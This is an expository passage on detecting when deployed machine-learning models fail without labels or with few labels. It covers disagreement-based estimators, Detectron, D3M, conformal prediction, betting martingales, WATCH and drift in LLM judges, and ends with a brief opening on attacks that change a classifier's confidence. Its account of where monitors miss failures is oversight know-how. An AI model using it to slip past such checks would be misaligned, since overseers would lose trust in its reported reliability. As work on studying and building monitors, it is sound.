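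The rate at which two networks disagree, when trained on the same data from different random starts, can also be used to estimate their error rate. Suppose 80% of such networks answer A on some kind of input and 20% answer B. Two random networks disagree with probability $2\times0.8\times0.2=0.32$. If A is right 80% of the time and B 20%, a random network is also wrong with probability 0.32. But if each answer is right half the time, the error rate is 0.50, while the disagreement rate is still 0.32. The method therefore assumes that the networks' votes are calibrated on the new data, and it misses errors that the networks share.

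Agreement-on-the-line, which Baek and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates accuracy using a collection of models. For many shifts in the data, a model's accuracy on new data is close to a linear function of its accuracy on old data (after a transformation of both), and agreement between pairs of models follows nearly the same line. An analyst can measure agreement without correct answers, fit the line and use it to estimate a model's accuracy on the new data. The method doesn't require calibrated confidence, but it requires the two lines to match on the new data, which the analyst can't check without some correct answers.

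Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence. The analyst chooses a threshold $t$ so that the share of old examples with confidence below $t$ equals the model's error rate on them. The estimated error rate on new data is the share of new examples with confidence below $t$. If the model got 100 of 1,000 old examples wrong and the hundredth-lowest confidence was 0.62, the threshold would be about 0.62. If 250 of 1,000 new examples then fell below it, the estimated error rate would be 25%.

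The confidence values don't have to be accurate probabilities, but the error estimate is correct only if there are as many wrong answers above the threshold as right answers below it. A shift in the inputs can upset this balance. Suppose a model is wrong on inputs between 0 and 2 and right on inputs between 2 and 4, and its confidence is lowest at 2 and rises evenly on both sides. If the old inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 4, half the answers are wrong, so the threshold is set to put half the inputs, those between 1 and 3, below it. If the new inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2, every answer is wrong, but only half fall below the threshold, so the estimated error is still 50%. This example simplifies a failure that Garg and colleagues describe in their theoretical model.

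They compared the methods on many datasets, after applying temperature scaling on old data. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy.

| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement of two networks | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected photographs | 6.89 | 4.77 | 2.85 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 6.23 | 0.80 |
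| Satellite images of land use | 12.84 | 5.74 | 2.72 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.38 | 17.87 | 1.59 |
| Non-living objects, familiar kinds | 16.14 | 16.63 | 10.26 |
| Non-living objects, new kinds | 29.87 | 29.56 | 18.26 |

Average thresholded confidence did best in every row, but was still off by 18 points when the images showed new kinds of object within the known classes. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) found that earlier estimators usually overestimated accuracy, which is the dangerous direction, and that the overestimate grew as true accuracy fell. The estimates were good on average, but nothing indicated which individual ones to trust.

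### Testing for a drop beyond a set margin

An overseer may only need to know whether accuracy has fallen by more than some acceptable margin $m$. The suitability filter that Pouget and colleagues propose is designed for this. It starts from signals such as the model's highest class probability and its entropy. On held-out labelled data, the provider fits a logistic regression that turns the signals $s(x)$ into a probability that the model's answer is right:

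$$p_c(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^{\top}s(x)+b)}} .$$

The filter then compares the average of $p_c$ on the old test data with its average on the new data. It uses a non-inferiority test, which starts by assuming that the new average is lower by more than $m$. The filter outputs "suitable" if the test rejects this assumption and "inconclusive" otherwise, so a small sample leads to "inconclusive" instead of false reassurance.

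Suppose the averages are 0.900 and 0.885, the margin is 0.03, and $p_c$ has a standard deviation of 0.15 in both sets. With 400 examples in each set, the p-value is about 0.08, which is inconclusive at the 5% level. With 1,600 in each, it is about 0.002, so the filter classifies the model as suitable.

Pouget and colleagues ran about 29,000 experiments on real shifts in satellite images, online comments and cell images. For the satellite images, the filter detected every accuracy drop of more than 3%. But the 5% level accounts only for sampling error. The provider has calibrated $p_c$ on old data, and Pouget and colleagues accept that, without further assumptions, it isn't guaranteed to be calibrated on new data. If the new data are assumed to be a subgroup of the old, the provider can calibrate $p_c$ for many subgroups in advance. Otherwise, Pouget and colleagues recommend continued quality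 checks and a stricter margin. The model that outputs 90% every time would always pass the filter.

### Models that fit the old data but differ on the new

Disagreement tests look for other models that fit the old data as well as the deployed model does but give different answers on the new data. If such models are easy to find, the old data do not determine which of the new answers are right. Refitting the straight line with a quadratic term had the same purpose.

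Detectron, the method of Ginsberg and colleagues, trains these alternatives deliberately. Given a deployed classifier $f$, labelled data $P$ and a small unlabelled batch $Q$, it trains a new classifier $g$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{|P\cup Q|}\Bigl(\sum_{(x,y)\in P}\ell(g(x),y)+\lambda\sum_{x\in Q}\tilde\ell(g(x),f(x))\Bigr).$$

The first sum penalises wrong answers on the old data. The second penalises agreement with $f$ on the new batch, and it falls as $g$ spreads its probability over the classes $f$ did not predict. The weight $\lambda$ is $1/(|Q|+1)$. With 20 new inputs, disagreeing on all of them would count for 20/21 as much as one correct answer on the old data, so fitting the old data takes priority.

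After each round, Detectron removes the inputs on which $g$ disagreed with $f$ and trains another classifier on the rest, up to five in all. The test statistic is the share of the batch on which any of these classifiers disagreed with $f$. A flexible network can learn to disagree on some ordinary inputs, so Ginsberg and colleagues repeat the procedure on 100 batches of unseen ordinary data. Detectron raises an alarm if the new batch has more disagreement than 95% of the ordinary ones. Another version compares the entropy of the classifiers' averaged predictions instead.

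In an experiment with photographs, accuracy rose on the inputs that remained after each round. This suggests that the classifiers disagreed first where $f$ was most often wrong. However, $f$ may be right where the alternatives are wrong, so a high disagreement rate does not measure error.

Rosenfeld and Garg turn the same idea into an upper limit on error. The disagreement discrepancy between a model $h$ and another classifier $h'$ is their disagreement rate on new data minus their rate on old data:

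$$\Delta(h,h')=\epsilon_{\text{new}}(h,h')-\epsilon_{\text{old}}(h,h') .$$

If $h'$ were the true rule, this would be exactly the rise in the model's error. The true rule is unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg search for a critic, a classifier $h'$ that makes the discrepancy as large as possible, and assume that the true rule would not give a larger one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new error is then at most

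$$\epsilon_{\text{old}}(h)+\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_{\text{old}}+4n_{\text{new}})\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{old}}\,n_{\text{new}}}},$$

where the first two terms come from samples of $n_{\text{old}}$ and $n_{\text{new}}$ examples. With 5,000 of each and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is about 0.04.

In the flu example, the best critic based on coughing alone is the rule that nobody has flu. It disagrees with the program on 18% of old patients and 50% of new ones, so the discrepancy is 0.32. Without the sampling term, the limit on the error is 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42. This limit holds for the epidemic (error 0.10) and the new referrals (0.26), but not for the new virus (0.50).

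For deep networks, the critics are linear functions of the network's own features or class scores. The assumption is plausible if those features contain enough information for a simple rule to do well on the new data. Rosenfeld and Garg report that the limit held in almost every experiment, including some where accuracy fell by 70%, and that the few violations involved one type of learned features. They also show that, apart from sampling error, the assumption holds exactly when the limit does, so an overseer who doubts the assumption for a new shift has no independent guarantee that the limit holds.

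### D3M, step by step

Detectron needs the training data at every check and has to train new classifiers each time. D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring, avoids both. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, replace the search for alternative classifiers with draws from a Bayesian last layer:

1. Train. Most of the network is ordinary, but for each input the last layer outputs a normal distribution over the class scores. Averaging the softmax probabilities over draws from this distribution gives the main prediction.
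2. Calibrate. D3M takes a random batch of $m$ ordinary held-out inputs and draws 5,000 sets of scores. It turns each set into probabilities and randomly picks a class for each input accordingly. For each set, it computes the share of inputs whose class differs from the main prediction, and it records the largest share. It repeats this for 1,000 batches.
3. Deploy. D3M computes the largest share in the same way for $m$ new inputs. It raises an alarm if the result reaches the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the recorded values, where $\alpha$ is the intended false alarm rate.

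Suppose each random pick has a 5% chance of differing from the main prediction on ordinary data. For a batch of 20 inputs, a set of picks differs on one input on average, and the maximum across 5,000 sets is usually six. If new inputs raise the chance to 15%, the maximum is typically about ten, so taking the maximum amplifies a moderate rise in uncertainty.

D3M draws the scores for each input independently, so the largest share depends only on how likely each input is to get a class other than the main prediction. It therefore measures the model's own uncertainty, and an input that the model gets wrong with near-total confidence adds almost nothing to it. In this respect, D3M is closer to monitoring confidence than to Detectron's search for alternative classifiers.

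The theoretical guarantees are for an idealised D3M, which searches all the models that fit the old data well enough. They assume that the rule linking inputs to answers has not changed. Even then, the method can't detect some harmful shifts. For example, two models that are each wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs may disagree on up to 10% of them. If the largest disagreement between the deployed model and any alternative is 8% on new data, D3M treats this as normal, even if that alternative used to disagree with the deployed model on only 2% of inputs. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the detection rate in such cases is on the order of the false alarm rate, however much data the monitor collects. Such cases are less likely when the deployed model is more accurate, because fewer alternatives fit the old data as well.

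### Detection rates

Ginsberg et al. and Nguyen et al. used the same three tests. In the heart disease test, classifiers trained on data from patients in Cleveland and Hungary were tested on data from patients in Switzerland and Long Beach, California. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of 2,000 photographs collected to imitate CIFAR-10, and many models are slightly less accurate on it than on CIFAR-10. Camelyon17 contains images, from several hospitals, of lymph node tissue that may show cancer. Each shift reduces accuracy, so an ideal monitor would always raise an alarm. The table shows the share of batches on which each method raised an alarm, for batches of 10 and 50 inputs.

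| Method | Heart, 10 | Heart, 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Camelyon17, 10 | Camelyon17, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box shift detection | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Classifier two-sample test | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
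| Detectron, disagreement | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Detectron, entropy | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| D3M | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The relative Mahalanobis distance and the classifier two-sample test detected the shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 no more than 5% of the time, which is their false alarm rate. The photographs in the two datasets look much alike, even though models make more mistakes on CIFAR-10.1. Detectron and the ensemble detected the shift far more often.

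The comparison favours D3M because its intended false alarm rate was 10%, while the figures for the other methods come from tests at 5%. Nguyen and colleagues also left out the entropy version of Detectron, which did better than D3M in five of the six columns. They counted only training runs in which D3M's false alarm rate on ordinary data was below 10%, and chose its settings partly to maximise the detection rate on the shifted data. A hospital could check the false alarm rate before deployment but couldn't tune the monitor on a shift that hadn't happened yet.

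D3M's results also varied widely between runs. With 20 heart patients, the average detection rate was 0.25 and the standard deviation was 0.28. With 200 inputs, however, the average was at least 0.99 on all three tests. D3M's main advantage is that a hospital can run it without keeping the training data or retraining anything.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on a model that predicted death within 14 days, using the records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. When they trained the model on older records and tested it on later half-years, its performance hardly fell, and D3M's false alarm rate stayed low at a 5% setting. When they trained it on patients aged 18 to 52 and mixed in patients over 85, its performance clearly fell, and D3M detected the change about as well as the other methods. They report these rates only in charts. The contrast is useful because a monitor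 that raised an alarm at every change in the records would have failed the first test.

### Disturbing the input or the model

One way to look for likely errors is to rotate or blur an image slightly and check whether the model's prediction changes. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested this with six mild changes to each image. On clean data, the consistency of predictions was worse at finding errors than the model's ordinary confidence. For one group of networks, the AUROC was 0.057 lower, and the check took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Consistency did add information when noise had corrupted the images, but this advantage did not carry over to other kinds of shift. Models for retinal scans also made many wrong predictions that stayed the same under every change.

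Lee and Har disturb the model's weights instead. Their method is for robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into continuous movements, and so have no class probabilities. For selected weight matrices $W_0$, they create altered versions

$$W^{(k)}=W_0+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}}A^{(k)}\bigl(B^{(k)}\bigr)^{\top},$$

where $A^{(k)}$ and $B^{(k)}$ are narrow matrices of random numbers, $d_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs to the layer and $\sigma$ sets the size of the disturbance. The original policy controls the robot, while four altered copies compute what they would have done. The uncertainty score is the variance among the five proposed movements, averaged over recent steps. The copies are cheaper to create than a deep ensemble because they need no training, but they stay close to the original policy and may share its mistakes.

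Lee and Har set the alarm threshold from 50 successful runs on ordinary tasks. They recorded the highest score in each run and took the 49th smallest of the 50 values. By a conformal argument, which the next section explains, a new successful run on ordinary tasks has at most a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm. They then used the same threshold on 12 sets of altered tasks, with 500 runs in each. The altered tasks had objects in new positions, new surroundings, or objects with a different colour, texture or size.

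The guarantee does not cover altered tasks, so the threshold's performance on them had to be measured by experiment. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without a false alarm, was 0.760. If the two error rates were equal, the monitor would miss 24% of failures and raise false alarms in 24% of successful runs. The average AUROC was 0.866, compared with 0.814 for a method that sampled several movements from the unaltered policy. On the hardest set, with familiar objects in new positions, the AUROC was only 0.640. In failed runs, alarms came on average a little over halfway through.

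A good ranking did not guarantee that the fixed threshold would work. On one set of tasks with new surroundings, the distance-based novelty score ranked most failures above most successes, with an AUROC of 0.948. But the threshold had been set on ordinary runs and was in the wrong place for these tasks, so balanced accuracy was only 0.682.

Lee and Har trained a real robot arm to put a green cup in a box, then tested it with a black one. The weight-disturbance score had an AUROC of 0.862, while a novelty score based on a network's prediction error reached 0.948. They suggest that novelty may be a better guide to failure when the robot has only one task. The weight-disturbance score was also sensitive to $\sigma$. On green-cup runs, its AUROC was 0.750 with $\sigma=0.1$ but 0.400, worse than chance, with $\sigma=0.3$. Lee and Har needed 30 runs already labeled as successes or failures to choose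 $\sigma$.

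## Monitoring a deployed model with some correct answers

A few correct answers can help tell apart changes that no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish. In the flu example, three different changes produced identical data for the monitor. If the clinic tested 50 randomly chosen patients for flu, it would find about 5 errors in the epidemic, 13 with the new referrals and 25 with the new virus.

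### How many cases to check

Suppose a model gives 95% intervals, so it promises to miss the true value 5% of the time, and an overseer wants to know whether the miss rate has risen to 10%. The overseer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants a 90% chance of detecting the rise. The usual normal approximation gives the number of cases to check:

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.05\times0.95}+1.282\sqrt{0.10\times0.90}}{0.10-0.05}\right)^2\approx 220 .$$

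The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 are the normal distribution's cut-offs for a 5% false alarm rate and 90% power. In 220 cases, the overseer should find about 11 misses if the promised 5% miss rate holds and 22 if it has doubled, and would raise the alarm at about 17. Detecting a smaller change takes far more cases, about 4,400 for a rise from 5% to 6%.

### Repeated looks and a betting test

This calculation holds only if the overseer tests once. An overseer who ran a 5% test on a fresh batch every day would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. Retesting the accumulated data also raises the false-alarm rate, but more slowly, because successive tests share most of their cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using a biased coin and a standard lower bound on its bias. At any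 single sample size, the bound failed in about 10% of runs, as intended. When they recomputed it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had failed at least once soon exceeded 10%. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested the common industry practice of repeating a rolling 5% test at every new observation, and it raised alarms on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

A betting test allows any number of looks. Imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model misses more often than it promises. Each miss multiplies the wealth by 2, and each hit multiplies it by 0.947. If the true miss rate is 5%, the average factor is

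$$0.05\times 2+0.95\times 0.947=1.00,$$

so the gambler expects neither to gain nor to lose. A process like this is called a test martingale. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative martingale that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. An overseer who raises the alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however often they look.

If the true miss rate is 10%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.0207 per case on average. Dividing $\ln 20$ by this gives an average of about 145 cases. The exact average is nearer 157, because the last miss usually takes the wealth somewhat past 20. This is still fewer than 220, although an unlucky run can take much longer.

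The factors are the ratios of each result's probability at a 10% miss rate to its probability at 5%, so they suit a rise to 10%. At a true rate of 7%, the wealth would tend to shrink. Factors of 1.4 and 0.979 would work there, but would need about 800 cases. Software can adjust the bets as it goes, and the guarantee still holds as long as each bet is fixed before its result is known.

Another problem is that a long healthy period delays the alarm. As *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) points out, a model usually works normally for a long and unknown time before anything changes. After 1,000 cases at the promised 5% miss rate, the gambler's wealth has typically fallen below a ten-millionth of its starting value. If the miss rate then doubles, the alarm takes nearly 1,000 more cases to go off.

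*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) starts a new bet at every case and divides the initial stake among the bets, so that the one starting at case $\tau$ gets a share of $1/(\tau(\tau+1))$. The 5% limit still holds, but late bets get tiny stakes. In the example, the bet that starts at case 1,001 would still need more than 800 cases to raise an alarm. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure gives every bet a full stake and reacts faster, but it guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least some chosen number of cases.

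### Conformal prediction

A betting test checks a promise that a model has already made. Conformal prediction uses checked cases to make a new one. In its simplest form, called split conformal prediction, it works as follows:

1. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits an input, such as one minus the model's probability for that answer.
2. Compute the score of the correct answer in each of $n$ checked cases that the model did not train on.
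3. For a miss rate of $\alpha$, take the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest score as the threshold.
4. For a new input, return every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 checked cases and $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the method returns every answer with a probability of at least 0.2. A photograph with probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01 for "dog", "wolf" and "fox" gets the set {dog}, while one with 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 gets all three labels.

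The set contains the correct answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The new case's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the lowest 90. By the same argument, a new successful run has a 3.9% chance of triggering Lee and Har's robot alarm, because its score would have to be one of the two highest among 51 runs.

The guarantee holds even for a bad model, though its prediction sets are larger. But it requires the checked cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Cases drawn independently from the same source are exchangeable, but distribution shift usually violates this condition.

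Even with exchangeable data, the coverage guarantee holds only on average. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has memorised 90% of the population and learned nothing about the rest. Its prediction sets can reach 90% coverage by always including the right answer for the memorised cases and never including it for the others.

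Weighted conformal prediction adapts the threshold to covariate shift by weighting the old scores, as the covariate-shift estimate in the flu example weighted the old errors. Suppose 80% of the checked patients are young and 20% are old, but the new population is split evenly. Each young patient's score gets a weight of 0.625 and each old patient's a weight of 2.5. The weighting restores the guarantee if the weights are right and the same assumptions hold.

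Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about how the data change. It adjusts the working miss rate $\alpha_t$ after each case:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise. With a 5% target and $\gamma=0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0095, which enlarges the next sets, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nineteen hits cancel one miss, which forces the long-run miss rate towards 5%. The rate is guaranteed to be within about 10 percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases and within 1 point after 10,000.

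The method needs the correct answer to every case, and its guarantee is weak. A system could meet it by returning every possible answer 95% of the time and an empty set the rest of the time. As the model gets worse, the correction enlarges the sets and keeps coverage near 95%, which can hide the decline. An overseer therefore has to monitor the size of the sets as well as the miss rate.

### Betting on ranks

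Conformal martingales combine the two ideas. For each new case, the monitor computes a conformal p-value, the share of all scores so far that are at least as high as the new one (with ties broken at random). If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the monitor bets that they are not. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, multiply the wealth by

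$$h(p)=1+\epsilon(p-0.5),\qquad \epsilon\in\{-1,0,1\}.$$

A bet on small p-values uses $\epsilon=-1$, so a p-value of 0.02 multiplies the wealth by 1.48 and one of 0.90 multiplies it by 0.60. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) distinguishes the martingale, which tests whether the stream as a whole still behaves as before, from ordinary conformal detection, which looks for unusual individual cases.

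Evidence of a shift can fade, because cases from after the change join the comparison pool and make later ones look ordinary. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* describes a remedy that compares every new score with a fixed reference set. But the median of 100 reference scores might, by chance, sit at the 45th percentile of the true distribution. Then 55% of new scores would exceed it even without a shift, and a test that learned this pattern would keep accumulating false evidence of one. The method therefore includes a penalty for error in the reference set. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) also uses a fixed set, but supports its false alarm limit only with experiments, not a proof.

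Farran applies the same kind of bet to calibration. For each case, his monitor records where the true value fell in the predicted distribution, as in leave-one-out checking, and raises an alarm if the pattern of these positions changes. By design, it ignores constant miscalibration, so a model whose 95% intervals have covered only 60% of true values since the first day would not trigger it.

Standard conformal martingales also react to harmless changes. Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH to tell these from harmful ones. Their example is a program that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A mild shift towards young adults, whose risk it predicts well, is harmless, but a shift to a much older population or a new microbe that is severe in children is harmful.

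WATCH runs two martingales, one that uses only the inputs and a main one that also uses the correct answers. When the input martingale detects a change, WATCH trains a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones and uses its output to reweight the old scores. The main martingale then tests whether the reweighted scores match the new ones. If they do, WATCH raises no alarm. If both martingales have detected a change, WATCH diagnoses a covariate shift too extreme to correct. If only the main one has, it diagnoses a concept shift.

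In a test on medical spending data, the sets' coverage stayed above its 90% target after the inputs shifted. The standard martingale raised an alarm anyway, but WATCH did not. With brightened CIFAR-10 images, WATCH raised no alarm under mild and moderate shifts but did when 70% of the images had the strongest corruption. WATCH's diagnosis of the cause is less reliable than its alarm. If a harmless change in the patients coincided with a new microbe, both martingales would respond and WATCH would attribute the alarm to the inputs.

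The theorem behind WATCH originally lacked a necessary assumption. Prinster and colleagues found the omission while using an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to review their theory. The assumption holds in the setting they tested, so the omission does not affect their experimental results.

### Tracking the error rate itself

An overseer who cares only about harm can test for it directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas compute an upper bound $U$ on the model's old error rate and a lower bound $L_t$ on its new one, which stays valid however often the overseer looks. The alarm sounds when

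$$L_t>U+\epsilon_{\text{tol}},$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the largest rise the overseer will tolerate. In one of their simulations, 1,000 old cases put $U$ about 0.025 above the measured error. With that margin and a tolerance of 0.05, a model with a measured error of 5% would trigger the alarm only once its new error was shown to exceed 12.5%.

The test's results can surprise people who have looked at the data. Among several corruptions of handwritten digits, only shifting the digit's position consistently raised the network's error enough to trigger an alarm, though to a person this was arguably the mildest change. When fog was added to CIFAR-10 images, only the thickest of three levels consistently triggered one.

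If the data keep changing, the test tracks the average error since deployment, so low early error can delay detection of a late failure. Suppose the error is 5% for 1,000 cases and then jumps to 20%. Even with no statistical uncertainty, the average takes another 1,000 cases to reach 12.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at each case, but this again gives only the weaker guarantee about the average time to a false alarm.

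WATCH detected concept shifts faster than the risk-tracking test. On three data sets, it took an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for the risk-tracking test at the same false alarm limit. But a martingale responds to any change in the scores, including an improvement, while the risk-tracking test has to establish that errors have increased.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of correct answers this takes by adding guesses from another model. In its simplest form, the estimate is

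$$\hat R=\underbrace{\text{error by the guesses}}_{\text{many unchecked cases}}+\underbrace{\text{true error}-\text{error by the guesses}}_{\text{few checked cases}} .$$

If the guesses imply an error rate of 4% on both the checked and unchecked cases, but people find 10% on the checked cases, the estimate is 4% + (10% − 4%) = 10%. Bias in the guesses doesn't bias the estimate, which becomes less noisy when the guesses are good.

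The combined method raised alarms modestly sooner. With one checked and 15 unchecked images per step, an image classifier's error passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, a method using only the checked images raised one at about step 800, and a method using only the unchecked images raised no alarm. For a language model that answered questions, the alarm came at about step 500 instead of 530, and at about step 450 with better guesses from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. These tests allowed a total false alarm probability of 25%, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

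### Learning where an old model can be trusted

Checked cases can also show which of a model's answers to trust. Audited Conformal Prediction, a method by Zhou and colleagues, splits a small set of checked cases from the new population into two parts. The first part is used to train an audit model, which predicts whether the old model is right on a given input. If the old model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question and the audit model gives that answer a 70% chance of being right, the new probabilities are 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no". The second part is then used to set the conformal threshold for these probabilities.

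Zhou and colleagues tested the method on the Camelyon17 tissue images. 90% of the images came from the hospital where the old model was trained, and 10% came from another. They used 200 to 2,000 checked images. Every method reached 90% coverage on average, but standard conformal prediction's coverage was well below that on images where the old model was unreliable. The audit model raised coverage on those images without making the sets much larger on average. Retraining the old model on the same checked images produced overly large sets and did a poor job of separating easy images from hard ones.

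Another version sets thresholds for groups that the audit model marks as more or less reliable. Its guarantee for the truly unreliable cases depends on how well the audit model finds them. With a 90% target, coverage for a group $g$ is at least

$$0.90-1.1\times\frac{\text{share of all cases put in the wrong group}}{\text{share of cases in } g}.$$

If 10% of cases are unreliable and the audit model misplaces 2% of all cases, the guaranteed coverage falls to 68%. The guarantee is weakest for small groups of hard cases, and a small set of checked cases may contain few examples of them to learn from.

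### Calibration that can decline to give a threshold

Most conformal methods always return a threshold, but learn-then-test calibration may return none. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the threshold would break a stated limit, and it keeps the threshold only if the data reject that hypothesis. Suppose an engineer wants 90% confidence that an alarm's false alarm rate is at most 20%, and has ten successful robot runs with no false alarms. If the rate were 20%, the probability of seeing no false alarms in ten runs would be $0.8^{10}=0.107$. That is above the 0.1 cutoff, so the method can't certify the alarm. With 11 such runs the probability is 0.086, which is low enough if there is only one candidate threshold.

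Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, applied this to a probe that predicts robot failures from a policy's internal activations. They required the threshold to guarantee both a limit on false alarms and a minimum share of failures detected before they happened. For false alarm targets between 15% and 50%, the method returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 runs. Every threshold it did return met both targets on familiar tasks. A conformal method that always returned a threshold met its false alarm target in only 57% to 71% of runs.

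The guarantee failed on unfamiliar tasks because they are not exchangeable with the calibration runs. The false alarm target held in 40% to 86% of certified runs and the detection target in 57% to 90%. The conformal method met its false alarm target in at most 21%. The refusals reflect a lack of support in the calibration data, so they do not protect against a later shift. Another AI model, Gemini, labelled the failures from video, so the guarantees concern failures as Gemini identified them.

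The two guarantees together give a lower bound on how often an alarm is right. If 30% of runs fail, the probe detects 70% of failures and the false alarm rate is 20%, then 60% of alarms are right. If only 2% of runs fail, the figure drops to 7%.

### Late answers, biased samples and rare failures

All of these methods depend on when the correct answers arrive and which cases they cover. Suppose a bank takes six months to learn whether a borrower has kept up the payments. At ten checked loans a day, the betting test needs about 16 days of loans to detect a doubled miss rate, but the alarm sounds six months after the bank made those loans. Early answers may also be unrepresentative, since a borrower can default on a five-year loan in the first month but can't repay it in that time. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) finds that tests which allow continuous monitoring have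 not yet been applied to the evidence used in AI governance.

People also tend to check the cases that look doubtful. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with low confidence, of which 30% are wrong, and 900 with high confidence, of which 10% are wrong. Its overall error rate is 12%. A team that checks all the doubtful answers and 90 of the confident ones finds 39 errors in 190 cases, or 21%. Counting each checked confident answer ten times corrects this to 12%. But if the team checks only doubtful answers, the error rate among confident ones could double without anyone noticing. Detecting silent failures therefore requires checking some confident answers at random.

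Detecting rare failures takes much larger samples. A team needs about 12,000 cases to distinguish a failure rate of 0.2% from a promised 0.1%, with the same error limits as before. If it checks 1,000 cases and finds no failures, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%.

A failure confined to one group can barely change the overall miss rate. If the miss rate rises from 5% to 15% in a tenth of cases, the overall rate rises only to 6%, and detecting that increase takes about 4,400 checked cases. Testing ten equal groups separately, with a stricter limit for each to keep the total false alarm rate at 5%, takes about 100 cases per group, or 1,000 in all. Li found the same effect when monitoring a language model's answers. Separate tests by topic detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while a pooled test never did, even when it checked 30% of answers. Testing by group works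 only if someone has chosen groups that separate the failing cases from the rest.

### When the judge is another model

Companies often use a second language model, the judge, to mark answers because people are slow and expensive. The marks can then change even if the product does not. Li proposes keeping a fixed set of anchors, examples that people have already marked. The judge marks them again at regular intervals, and a betting test monitors the gap between its marks and the human ones. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so a change in the gap must come from the judge. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the main test does, or soon after, the method attributes the main alarm to the judge.

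When Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another as the judge, the anchor test detected the change in all 60 runs, and the method never attributed it to the product. A stricter marking instruction was harder to attribute because it also lowered the product's scores, but the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

The anchors reveal only changes in the judge, so they can miss an error that it has made from the start. Suppose a model gets 12 of 100 answers wrong, and the judge marks 8 of those correct because it makes the same mistakes. The measured error rate is then 4%. If the model later makes more of these shared mistakes, its true error rate rises, but the measured rate and the gap on the anchors stay the same. To find the error, people would have to mark some of the new answers using evidence that did not come from either model.

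## Attacks and optimisation that corrupt uncertainty estimates

Most of the failures described so far happen by accident, because the data change or the model is wrong. People can also cause them deliberately, and an automatic search for high-scoring answers can cause them unintentionally. Either way, the overseer no longer sees a random sample of cases, which many of the earlier diagnostics require.

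### Changing confidence without changing answers

A classifier's answer depends only on which class gets the highest probability. A small change to an image can therefore raise or lower the classifier's confidence without changing its answer.

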